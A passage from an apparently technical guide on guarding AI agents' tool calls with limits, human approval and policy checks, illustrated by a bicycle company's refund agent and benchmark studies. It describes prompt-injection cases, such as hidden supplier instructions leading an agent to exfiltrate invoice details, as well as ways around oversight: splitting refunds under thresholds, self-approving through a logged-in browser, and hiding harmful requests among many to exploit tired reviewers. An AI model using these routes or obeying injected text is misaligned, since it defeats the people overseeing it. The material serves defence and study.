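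| `delete_file` | Up to 20 files inside the work folder | 21 to 500 files inside the work folder | More than 500 files, or any file outside the work folder |

The refund thresholds apply to the day's total because an agent could otherwise avoid the reviewer by splitting a €120 refund into three of €40. The deletion thresholds need a running count for the same reason. Wrongly deleting 20 files does little harm as long as they stay in the trash folder, so Brindle can set the deletion threshold fairly high. If it removed the trash folder, it would have to lower the threshold.

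Values compared with a threshold have to be trusted attributes. In *Agentao*'s example, a support agent may send a reply to a customer if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model writes the confidence value as one of the tool's arguments, so a hostile email can mislead it into writing 0.95.

### The cost of reviewing

Suppose Brindle has grown and its agent now requests 400 refunds a day. A careful review takes about two minutes, because the reviewer has to open the invoice and the delivery record. Reviewing every refund would take about 13 hours a day, which is more than one person can do.

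With thresholds, the program allows 320 small refunds, refuses 8 and sends about 72 to a person. Reviewing those takes 144 minutes, or 2.4 hours. But the requests won't arrive evenly. If 40 come in during the hour after a failed delivery round, they take 80 minutes to review, and a lone reviewer falls behind.

Nobody reviews the 320 small refunds before the money goes out. With the €50 threshold alone, a faulty agent could work through 6,000 customers and pay out €300,000 in a day. Brindle therefore also limits unreviewed refunds to a total of €6,000 a day, which is the most it can lose on them in a day. On an ordinary day, 320 refunds averaging €15 come to €4,800, which is within the limit.

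If that allowance runs out, the program should stop the small refunds and alert a supervisor. Sending the refunds to the reviewers instead would overload them when something has probably gone wrong.

Reviewing the small refunds as well would take another 10.7 hours a day, which would cost €267 at an assumed €25 an hour. To cover that cost, reviewers would have to stop 18 wrong €15 refunds a day, more than one in twenty of the small refunds.

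The 72 reviewed refunds can lose money too. At up to €200 each, they could total €14,400 if reviewers approved them all. The company-wide limit has to include approved refunds, although at this volume it would have to be higher than the €5,000 suggested for a smaller Brindle.

### What rules catch and what people catch

A rule applies the same test to the last refund of the day as to the first, but it tests only the conditions somebody has written down. If the limit is three refunds per customer, the rule blocks a fourth, whatever the explanation. A rule can also add up amounts that no single reviewer sees, such as small refunds that five employees' agents have made to one account.

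A reviewer can notice that the courier's photograph shows the bicycle at the customer's door, even though the agent gave the reason as `not_delivered`. A reviewer who knows that a flood has closed the Lyon depot will understand why 30 customers there want refunds at once. If a customer was hurt when her brake failed, a reviewer will see that she needs a phone call from Brindle more than a €120 refund, even though the refund breaks no rule.

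Some harmful calls get past both rules and reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent fill a file called `report.csv` with the details of every invoice. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor this file. A rule that checks only this call would allow it, because the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and a reviewer who saw only the call would probably approve it too. To catch the problem, a rule has to track the data from step to step, as FORGE does, or the reviewer has to see where the file came from.

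### How people answer an agent's requests

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. High approval rates alone don't prove that this is happening, because most commands from a coding agent are harmless and should be approved.

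For an Anthropic experiment, a research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The model judge in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

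Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, so developers may do better on their own projects. Fatigue seems to be only part of the problem, since more than four in five testers missed the command even early in a session. Although the model judge scored better, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

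Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents on GitHub, with 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while the number of comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient.

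The agents also received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, a higher approval rate was partly justified. The change also varied among reviewers, with 52 per cent becoming more approving and 28 per cent less.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

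Tired reviewers also give an attacker something to exploit. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then gets worse. After *n* requests, the chance of a correct decision is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time after 40 requests and 20 per cent of the time after 65. In a test on 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could exploit this drop in accuracy by hiding one harmful request among dozens of harmless ones.

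Turan chose the curve and didn't fit it to real people, so Brindle can't use the simulation to work out how many requests a reviewer can handle. The simulation does show that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, asking them about more calls can make the system less safe. Brindle should at least divide its 72 refunds among several people.

### Fewer and clearer requests

Defenders of human review can reply that these reviewers faced too many prompts and learned too little from each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports this. In an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. (Some reports involved both.)

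Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better description helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
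| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer harmful requests, but they took somewhat longer and refused a few harmless ones. The benefit of the single statement is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all the requests were harmful, so reviewers at Brindle, where such requests should be rare, may be less alert than the volunteers were.

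Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't help by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

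The group with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. But they approved 66.8 per cent of the prompts for actions outside the task, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on every action. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only actions for which people had chosen "ask", and the study doesn't show why they differ. Under the rules, about 60 per cent of all actions outside the task went ahead, including those that ran automatically.

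People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled very little. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and no necessary one, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

Unlike these rules, Brindle's thresholds settle 328 of the 400 refunds without a prompt. They are worthwhile only if reviewers can improve the decisions on the other 72. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they want a different one rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read plans. One question about a list of 300 files may therefore work better than 15 questions about 20 files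 each.

Brindle can also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them, and removing targets that reward speed over scrutiny. For example, the program could occasionally show reviewers a refund request for an invoice that Brindle has already refunded in full, and discard it whatever they answer. If most reviewers approve it, Brindle should improve the screen or reduce the number of requests before relying on reviewers for larger sums.

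### What makes an approval valid

Suppose Claire Martin has had €45 refunded today, and the agent requests another €120 for a damaged bicycle. The total would be €165, so the program asks a billing supervisor. A screen that shows `issue_refund(customer_id="C-20418", amount_cents=12000)` is exact but makes her work out what it means. A better one reads:

> Refund €120 to Claire Martin in Lyon for invoice INV-7902. This is her second refund today and brings the total to €165. Brindle cannot take the money back. The employee's instruction was "Refund the repair cost if the damage happened in transit." The agent's reason for the refund is that the frame was damaged in transit. The courier's record shows delivery on 3 October with no damage reported. This request expires in 30 minutes.

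The program takes the name, the amounts and the courier's record from Brindle's own systems. It copies the employee's instruction word for word, so the supervisor can compare the refund with what the employee wanted. Only the reason comes from the model, and the screen labels it as the model's, because a misled agent may write a very persuasive reason.

The approval should cover only the call shown to the supervisor. If the model later changes the amount or the invoice, the program has to request a new approval. An approval for deletions should list the files rather than a pattern such as `exports/*.csv`, because new files could match the pattern before the tool runs. An approval for a script such as `tidy.py` should include a fingerprint of its contents (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file), because the agent could otherwise rewrite the script after the supervisor has read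 it.

An approval should also work only once and expire after a short time. Brindle can store each one in a table and use it up with a conditional update:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET    used_at = now()
WHERE  approval_id = 'A-3302'
AND    call_fingerprint = :fingerprint_of_this_call
AND    decision = 'approved'
AND    used_at IS NULL
AND    expires_at > now();
```

The program calculates the fingerprint from the tool's name and arguments. As with the refund totals, it refuses the call if the update changes no row, so two identical calls can't both use the approval. The same transaction should check the refund limits and reserve the money. For example, another agent may have refunded Claire €60 while the supervisor was reading, which would bring the total to €225. If the payment service doesn't reply, the program retries the refund it has already recorded, so the retry needs no new approval.

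Finally, the agent must not be able to approve its own request. The supervisor should answer on a page that requires her own login, and the agent should have no access to that login or to the approvals table. If the agent controls a browser where she is already logged in, it could click the approve button itself. The system should not treat a message in the conversation saying "approved by billing" as approval, whoever appears to have written it.

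Salerno and colleagues recommend that a refusal also specify whether it rejects one action or a whole approach. Brindle's supervisor could choose between "not this amount" and "no refund for this invoice". After the second answer, the program would refuse any further refund requests for that invoice, so the agent couldn't request €119 instead. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may click yes out of fatigue. The program should therefore keep asking, even after ten approvals in a row.

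Developers can sometimes check in advance that no route avoids the approval step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for agents whose possible steps form a fixed diagram. The program removes every human approval step from the diagram and searches from the start. If it can still reach the refund tool, some route has no approval. In a test of 18 example workflows, 55 per cent broke a policy requiring a human step, but the researchers built the workflows themselves, so the figure doesn't show how common the fault is in real companies. An agent that can call any tool at any time has no such diagram, so Brindle should make the refund tool itself check for the approval.

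### Single-use approval in Dogwood

Dogwood rules can only allow or deny a call, so a company that wants a person to approve a call has to write a rule that denies it until an approval appears in the session's history. AWS gives an example of an approval that works once, with a balance lookup standing in for the approval. The rule uses `since within` to allow a transfer only if `get_account_balance` has succeeded within the last hour and no transfer has succeeded since.

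| Calls in one session | Decision on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Balance lookup, then a transfer | Allow |
| Another transfer with no new lookup | Deny |
| New balance lookup, then a transfer | Allow |

The example shows how to make an approval expire and work only once, but the approval is a balance lookup, which is an ordinary tool call. An agent can make five transfers by looking up the balance five times. The lookup also isn't tied to a payee or an amount, so after one lookup the agent can send any sum to any account.

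A real deployment needs a step that only a person can complete. Brindle could add a tool called `get_approval`, which returns a result only after the supervisor has answered on her own page. The result would contain the invoice, amount and currency she approved. The temporal condition for `issue_refund` would then be as follows, with `!` meaning "not":

```
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Billing___issue_refund"::response{
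    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id
  }
  since within 30m
  AgentCore::Action::"Approvals___get_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.approved: true,
    output.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id,
    output.amount_cents: context.input.amount_cents,
    output.currency: context.input.currency
  }
};
```

This version still lets the agent repeat the refund if `get_approval` returns the same answer each time the agent calls it, because every call adds a fresh approval to the history. The tool has to return each answer only once.

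Dogwood also treats the approval as used only after the refund has succeeded, so two refund requests sent together could both pass. If the payment goes through but the tool returns an error, the approval can still be used for a second payment. Brindle can use the Dogwood rule to stop unapproved refunds at the gateway, but the refund tool should still mark the approval as used in the database before it contacts the payment service.

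### Hard limits and who may change them

A reviewer's approval should never override a hard limit. If a supervisor could approve a refund that takes a customer over €200, the limit would only determine when the agent has to ask, and a tired or deceived supervisor could let any amount through. In *Agentao*, a denied call never reaches the confirmation step. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar category of denied calls, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

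Brindle's supervisor can do much the same. If a customer deserves €300 today, she issues the refund herself in the billing system, under her own name and within her own spending authority, without changing the agent's limit. Her refund should count toward the customer's daily total, or the agent might pay the customer again that afternoon.

If such cases are common, the limit is probably too low, and its owner should change it. For refunds, the owner might be the head of finance; for regional access, the person responsible for data protection; and for file deletion, the system administrator. An employee whose request the rule has just blocked shouldn't be able to change the limit alone, and the agent should have no write access to the policy.

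A change to a limit should go through the same steps as a change to program code. The owner proposes it, a second person reads it, and the program records both names, the old and new values, and the reason. A temporary increase, such as a higher company-wide limit in the week after a warehouse fire, should have an end date that the program enforces. Once the new limit is in force, the agent must resubmit the refused call, and the program checks it against every rule again.

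## Testing the rules and what has been measured

Before a new limit takes effect, Brindle should test the code on invented calls, replay past calls through it, and run it on live traffic in log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. Once the limit starts refusing calls, somebody has to keep checking whether the refusals are right.

### Tests at each boundary

A unit test gives a piece of code one input and compares the result with the expected answer. Mistakes in a limit tend to show up exactly at the limit, where a programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=`, so Brindle should test the last value on each side. Its refund rule asks a supervisor above €50 a day and refuses anything above €200 or after three refunds:

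| Customer's refunds so far today | New request | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | €50.00 | Allow |
| None | €50.01 | Ask |
| One, of €170.00 | €30.00 | Ask |
| One, of €170.00 | €30.01 | Deny |
| Two, totalling €20.00 | €10.00 | Allow |
| Three, totalling €20.00 | €10.00 | Deny |
| None | €0.00 or −€100.00 | Deny |
| None, but €190.00 at 23:59 UTC yesterday | €190.00 at 00:00 UTC | Ask |
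| Unknown, because the database is down | €10.00 | Deny |

The region rule needs a test for each missing value and one for both missing. The deletion rule needs tests at 20, 21, 500 and 501 files, and for paths that lead out of the work folder. A programmer can check the tests by changing one limit by a cent in a copy of the rule and running them again, which should make at least one test fail.

Rules can pass their own tests and still make a task impossible. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. One policy told a shop's agent to authenticate the customer first. The drafted rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication. The system automatically repairs this problem within a single rule, but two rules can each block the tool the other needs. Brindle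 should therefore also run some complete tasks, from login to refund, with every rule switched on.

### Replaying past calls

Unit tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A replay runs old calls from the log through the new rule and lists the ones the rule would have refused. The log has to contain the facts as they stood at the time of each call. If the replay looks up an order's status today, it will find `delivered` and refuse an address change that was valid in March. If the new rule would have refused a refund, the replay should also leave that refund out of the customer's running total, even though the customer received the money.

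Yu and colleagues found a badly wrong rule by replaying it over recorded runs in which the agent had completed its task. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The drafted rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. In the replay, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended line, so the right fix was to remove the rule from the payment-request tool and keep it on the line-restoring tool.

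The program flags a rule when it refuses at least 90 per cent of a tool's calls in successful runs. This finds only rules that block a tool almost entirely, so Brindle should also read the individual refusals.

A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded agent carries on as if it had not been refused. It also tests the rule only against attacks and mistakes that have already occurred.

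### Precision and false blocks

A rule's precision is the share of its refusals that were right:

precision = correct blocks ÷ all blocks

Suppose Brindle replays 10,000 refund requests from a 25-day period, and the rule refuses 200. An employee compares each refusal with the written policy and finds that 150 of the refunds broke it. The other 50 refusals were false blocks, because the rule had counted earlier refunds that failed at the payment service. The rule's precision is 150 ÷ 200, or 75 per cent.

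The false-block rate uses a different denominator, the number of legitimate calls. If 9,830 of the 10,000 requests were legitimate, the rule wrongly refused 50 of them, or about 0.5 per cent. A manager can use this rate to see how often the rule disrupts ordinary work. Precision is more useful to an employee who has just seen a refusal, because one refusal in four is wrong. The rates of 2.3 and 5.0 per cent reported for Tether are false-block rates counted by run, so they do not directly measure its precision.

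Neither number measures what the rule missed. In this example, 170 requests broke the policy and the rule caught 150 of them, or 88 per cent. The other 20 went through because the model had supplied another customer's number. Brindle would have trouble finding these by spot checks, because a random sample of 200 from the 9,800 allowed requests would miss all 20 about two times in three. The reviewer will do better to check likely problem cases, such as refunds just under the limit or invoices that belong to someone other than the stated customer.

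Whoever reads the refusals should check whether the rule applied the policy correctly. If it didn't, as with the failed refunds, the programmer has a bug to fix. If it did and the result still seems unreasonable, the owner of the limit has to decide whether to change the limit.

### From log-only mode to enforcement

Live traffic contains things that old logs don't, such as a tool added last week or a new order status. AWS lets customers run a policy, including a history-based rule, in `LOG_ONLY` mode and later switch it to `ENFORCE`. A rule in log-only mode doesn't block anything, so Brindle should keep enforcing the old limit while it tests the new one.

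At about eight refusals a day, a week in log-only mode produces 56 decisions for the reviewer to read. For a company that bills by the month, the trial should also include the days when invoices go out. The log will probably overstate how many refunds a spending cap would refuse, because refunds that the cap would have stopped still go through and use up the customer's allowance.

Brindle can't learn from log-only mode how agents react to being refused, so it should start enforcement with a few employees. The reaction depends partly on how the refusal is worded. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare message, which said only that the call had not run, with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the bare message, an agent on a small model with 2 billion parameters made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. With the fuller message, it made 144 blocked calls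 while attempting 104. A rise in refusals may therefore come from one confused agent repeating itself, so Brindle should count distinct actions as well as calls.

Agents seldom recovered from a refusal, even with the hint. Across five models, they met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1 per cent of cases with the hint and 5.5 per cent without it. In some of the remaining cases, no permitted version of the action existed.

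Once the rule is in force, Brindle should watch three things:

- **Refusals, by rule and tool.** A sudden rise may mean an attack, a looping agent or a database field that somebody renamed. A fall to zero also needs investigation, because the agent may have found a route around the check.
- **False blocks.** Someone should read a sample every week, and employees should be able to dispute a refusal from the screen where it appears.
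- **Rule failures.** The log should record timeouts and missing data separately from refusals. If the check fails closed, an employee sees a refused refund in either case.

Each night, a program can also compare the payment service's list of refunds with the log of decisions. A refund with no matching decision bypassed the check. AWS's monitoring data show whether the engine evaluated its history-based rules for a request and how many milliseconds that took, but a completed evaluation doesn't mean that one of those rules determined the answer.

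### Four checks for a simulated airline

Brindle can measure how well its own rules work, but finding out whether such rules help agents in general takes research. The most detailed study of that question, by Reddy and colleagues in July 2026, used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. One language model plays the customer, and another plays the agent, which has a written policy and a set of tools. The benchmark scores the final state of the database. The airline part has 50 tasks, and its booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids.

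That design produces failures that go unnoticed. Of the failures observed, 78 per cent raised no tool error. For example, an agent could cancel a non-refundable booking, receive a confirmation and report success.

Reddy and colleagues put four checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools. One blocked cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments ruled out. The others covered baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and writing to a record the agent had not read. Each task ran five times with the gates and five times without them.

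| Agent's model | Success without gates | Success with gates | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The success rate rose mainly on tasks where a gate fired, as expected if the gates caused the improvement. On those 26 tasks, it rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, and the share of tasks it solved in all five trials rose from 8 to 26 per cent.

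In one task, the customer lies about a booking to get it cancelled. Across the models and settings tested, agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. A gate checks the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect the result. In another task, however, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

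The repeat used new random seeds, so the result for gpt-4o-mini is unlikely to be luck. But the same team ran it with the same tasks and gates. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the gates from the policy, tested them on one set of tasks, and did not try a more forceful prompt instead. Their gates also fail open, which would be the wrong choice for Brindle's refunds.

Gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a company choosing a model today would probably pick a stronger one. The run with gpt-5.2 is more relevant, but its result is much less certain because nobody repeated the run and the interval almost reaches zero. The gates fired in 43 of its 250 trials, compared with 83 for the smaller model. On three tasks where they fired, gpt-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them.

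### One good gate and one bad one

The researchers also audited what each gate had blocked, including a fifth gate they left out of the main test. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
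| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 40 blocked a change that the reference solution makes. The success rate alone would not have shown this, because the set as a whole did well.

The cancellation gate's record over 161 cases is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the gate never fails. Even 161 independent cases would be compatible with an error rate of almost 2 per cent, and these came from repeated runs of the same tasks. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to this gate, but the last column supports that only weakly. Removing the gate lowered the score by 2 points, far less than the 12 points it is supposed to explain, and they give no margin of error for the removals.

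Comparison with a reference solution can also make a gate's correct refusal look like a mistake. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a different gate on the same airline tasks. In one task, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes the flight. The agent asked for the flight change first, and the gate refused it, as the policy requires. An audit that only checked whether the refused call was in the reference solution would have recorded a false block.

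### Where the gates made no difference

Reddy and colleagues ran two negative controls, tests where they expected no benefit from the gates. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already reject many forbidden requests. If an agent tries to cancel a shipped order, for example, it gets an error and nothing changes. On eight retail tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 trials without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

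The other control used BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, with a gate that checked that each requested tool existed. The gate never triggered in 200 test cases, and the success rate was 52.5 per cent without it and 51.0 per cent with it.

It helps to find out what a tool already refuses before writing a rule for it. If Brindle's order system rejects late address changes, repeating that check at the gateway adds another place for a bug. The duplicate may still be worth having if it gives a clearer message or if Brindle doesn't control the tool.

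The researchers also looked for a second benchmark on which gates should help. It had to have permissive tools, rules that code can check against the database, and tasks that push the agent toward breaking those rules. They found none that met all three conditions. On eight airline tasks chosen because they push the agent this way, the gain was 30 points instead of 12, so the choice of tasks can more than double the apparent benefit.

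### What a higher airline score can mean

Other teams have since put their own checks in front of the τ²-bench tools, with mixed results.

| Team and agent's model | Tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Airline | 22.8% | 46.8% |
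| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues, five Qwen models | Airline, retail and telecom | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The two Gemma differences and the Qwen difference are small enough to be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues' figure is for refusals that included a hint. With refusals without a hint, success fell to 68.9 per cent, a statistically significant drop.

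An unusually large share of the airline tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports 24 such tasks out of 50, while the other 26 require the agent to change something. A check that blocks nearly every change could therefore help an agent pass almost half of the tasks.

In Yu and colleagues' run with Llama, the agent made only 28 changes to the database in 250 trials with the checks on, compared with 413 without them. It passed 117 of the trials with checks, so at least 89 of those passes must have involved no change. The checks prevented many violations, but an agent that hardly ever changes a booking would not satisfy an airline. A success rate is more informative when read alongside the number of permitted actions the agent completed.

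The retail result looks better for the checks on closer inspection. The agent made almost as many changes with the checks (582) as without them (611), while violations fell from 188 to 40.

### Progent

The airline gates enforce a company's standing policy. Progent, the default-deny system that checks tool names and arguments, instead writes a policy for each task and mainly defends against hostile instructions hidden in emails and web pages.

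The check is deterministic, and prohibitions override permissions, but a language model normally writes the rules. Before the agent starts work, the model drafts a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It has received no outside content at that point, so an attacker can't influence the draft.

Some tasks need facts that only turn up later, so the policy can change as the agent works:

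1. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It sees the call but not the result.
2. If so, it reads the result, which may contain hostile text, and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refused.
4. If it would not, Progent adopts the new policy at once. If it would, the change needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

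Suppose a Brindle employee asks the agent to email Claire Martin her October invoice. The first policy might allow a customer lookup and an email. After the lookup, an update could restrict the email to her address without approval, but an update that added `issue_refund` would need approval. The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but it doesn't guarantee that the first policy is good. Two runs of the same task may also start with different policies.

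Progent's developers tested it on the tasks and planted attacks in AgentDojo. With gpt-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Task success without attacks was 76.3 per cent, compared with 79.4 per cent for an unprotected agent, according to figures Yu and colleagues quote from the second version of the Progent paper. On the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In these tests, the developers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions.

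Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with Gemma in both roles. Attack success fell from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient. A policy based on that request can't restrict the account number, so it allows the attacker's. Their own system, which allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before, stopped every attack and completed 70.8 per cent of ordinary tasks. In one bill-paying task, it blocked the legitimate payment along with the attacker's.

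Yu and colleagues compared Progent with their own competing product, and they used a different model from the one Progent's developers used. Still, they explain where Progent failed, and the explanation follows from Progent's design.

### ActGov

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) finalizes the rules before deployment. A language model drafts them from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and recorded attacks. A solver searches for any combination of facts that would satisfy the rules but violate a stated safety requirement, and people review the result.

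When the agent proposes a tool call, ActGov fills in a fixed form about it. Ordinary code supplies most entries, such as whether the tool sends data out and whether the task allows that. A language model supplies a few others by choosing from a short list of answers, for example whether an email address came from the user, a trusted document or injected text. Fixed rules then allow the call, deny it or require approval.

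In Progent the language model may write the policy, and in ActGov it also supplies some of the facts for individual calls. The solver's guarantee covers the rules but not those facts. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's own, ActGov will apply its rules consistently to a false description.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov and Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions from outside content and ignore others.

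| Benchmark and agent's model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With ActGov | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With ActGov | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 73.5% | 51.0% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 3.6% | 0.0% | 65.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
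| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% | 0.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% | 0.4% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% | 0.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% | 21.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 11.1% | 0.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 3.3% |

Progent also kept the attack success rate below 3 per cent in every row, but on AgentDyn it blocked most of the ordinary work. That fits the weakness in the banking test, since many AgentDyn tasks depend on targets that the user's request doesn't name.

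The comparison, however, gives ActGov an advantage. Its developers prepared its rules on half of each benchmark's task-attack pairs, over ten rounds with GPT-5.5 and human review, and tested them on the other half. Progent had no such preparation. The AgentDyn scores for ordinary tasks also appear to cover all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks, so they probably include some that were used to prepare ActGov's rules.

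ActGov did badly when its rules were prepared on one benchmark and tested on another. With rules prepared on AgentDojo, the DeepSeek agent completed 10.0 per cent of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0 per cent using rules prepared on AgentDyn. With AgentDyn's rules, it completed 22.4 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 75.5 per cent using AgentDojo's own. No attacks succeeded in either case, but an agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker few openings. A company that adds a new set of tools will probably need to prepare its rules again.

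### The cost in time

Checks in ordinary code take almost no time. Yu and colleagues report that theirs take microseconds, although a real system also needs time to fetch the facts. When they rebuilt PolicyGuard, which has a language model read the conversation before every change, the average airline simulation took 74 per cent longer.

Progent's check is similarly light, but the system has to wait for a model to draft the policy and sometimes revise it. This wait can be noticeable, as it was with the task policies that models wrote for Sapien. Zhang and colleagues claim that ActGov adds little delay because its solver runs only before deployment, but they publish no timings, and some entries in its form require a model.

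### How far the results reach

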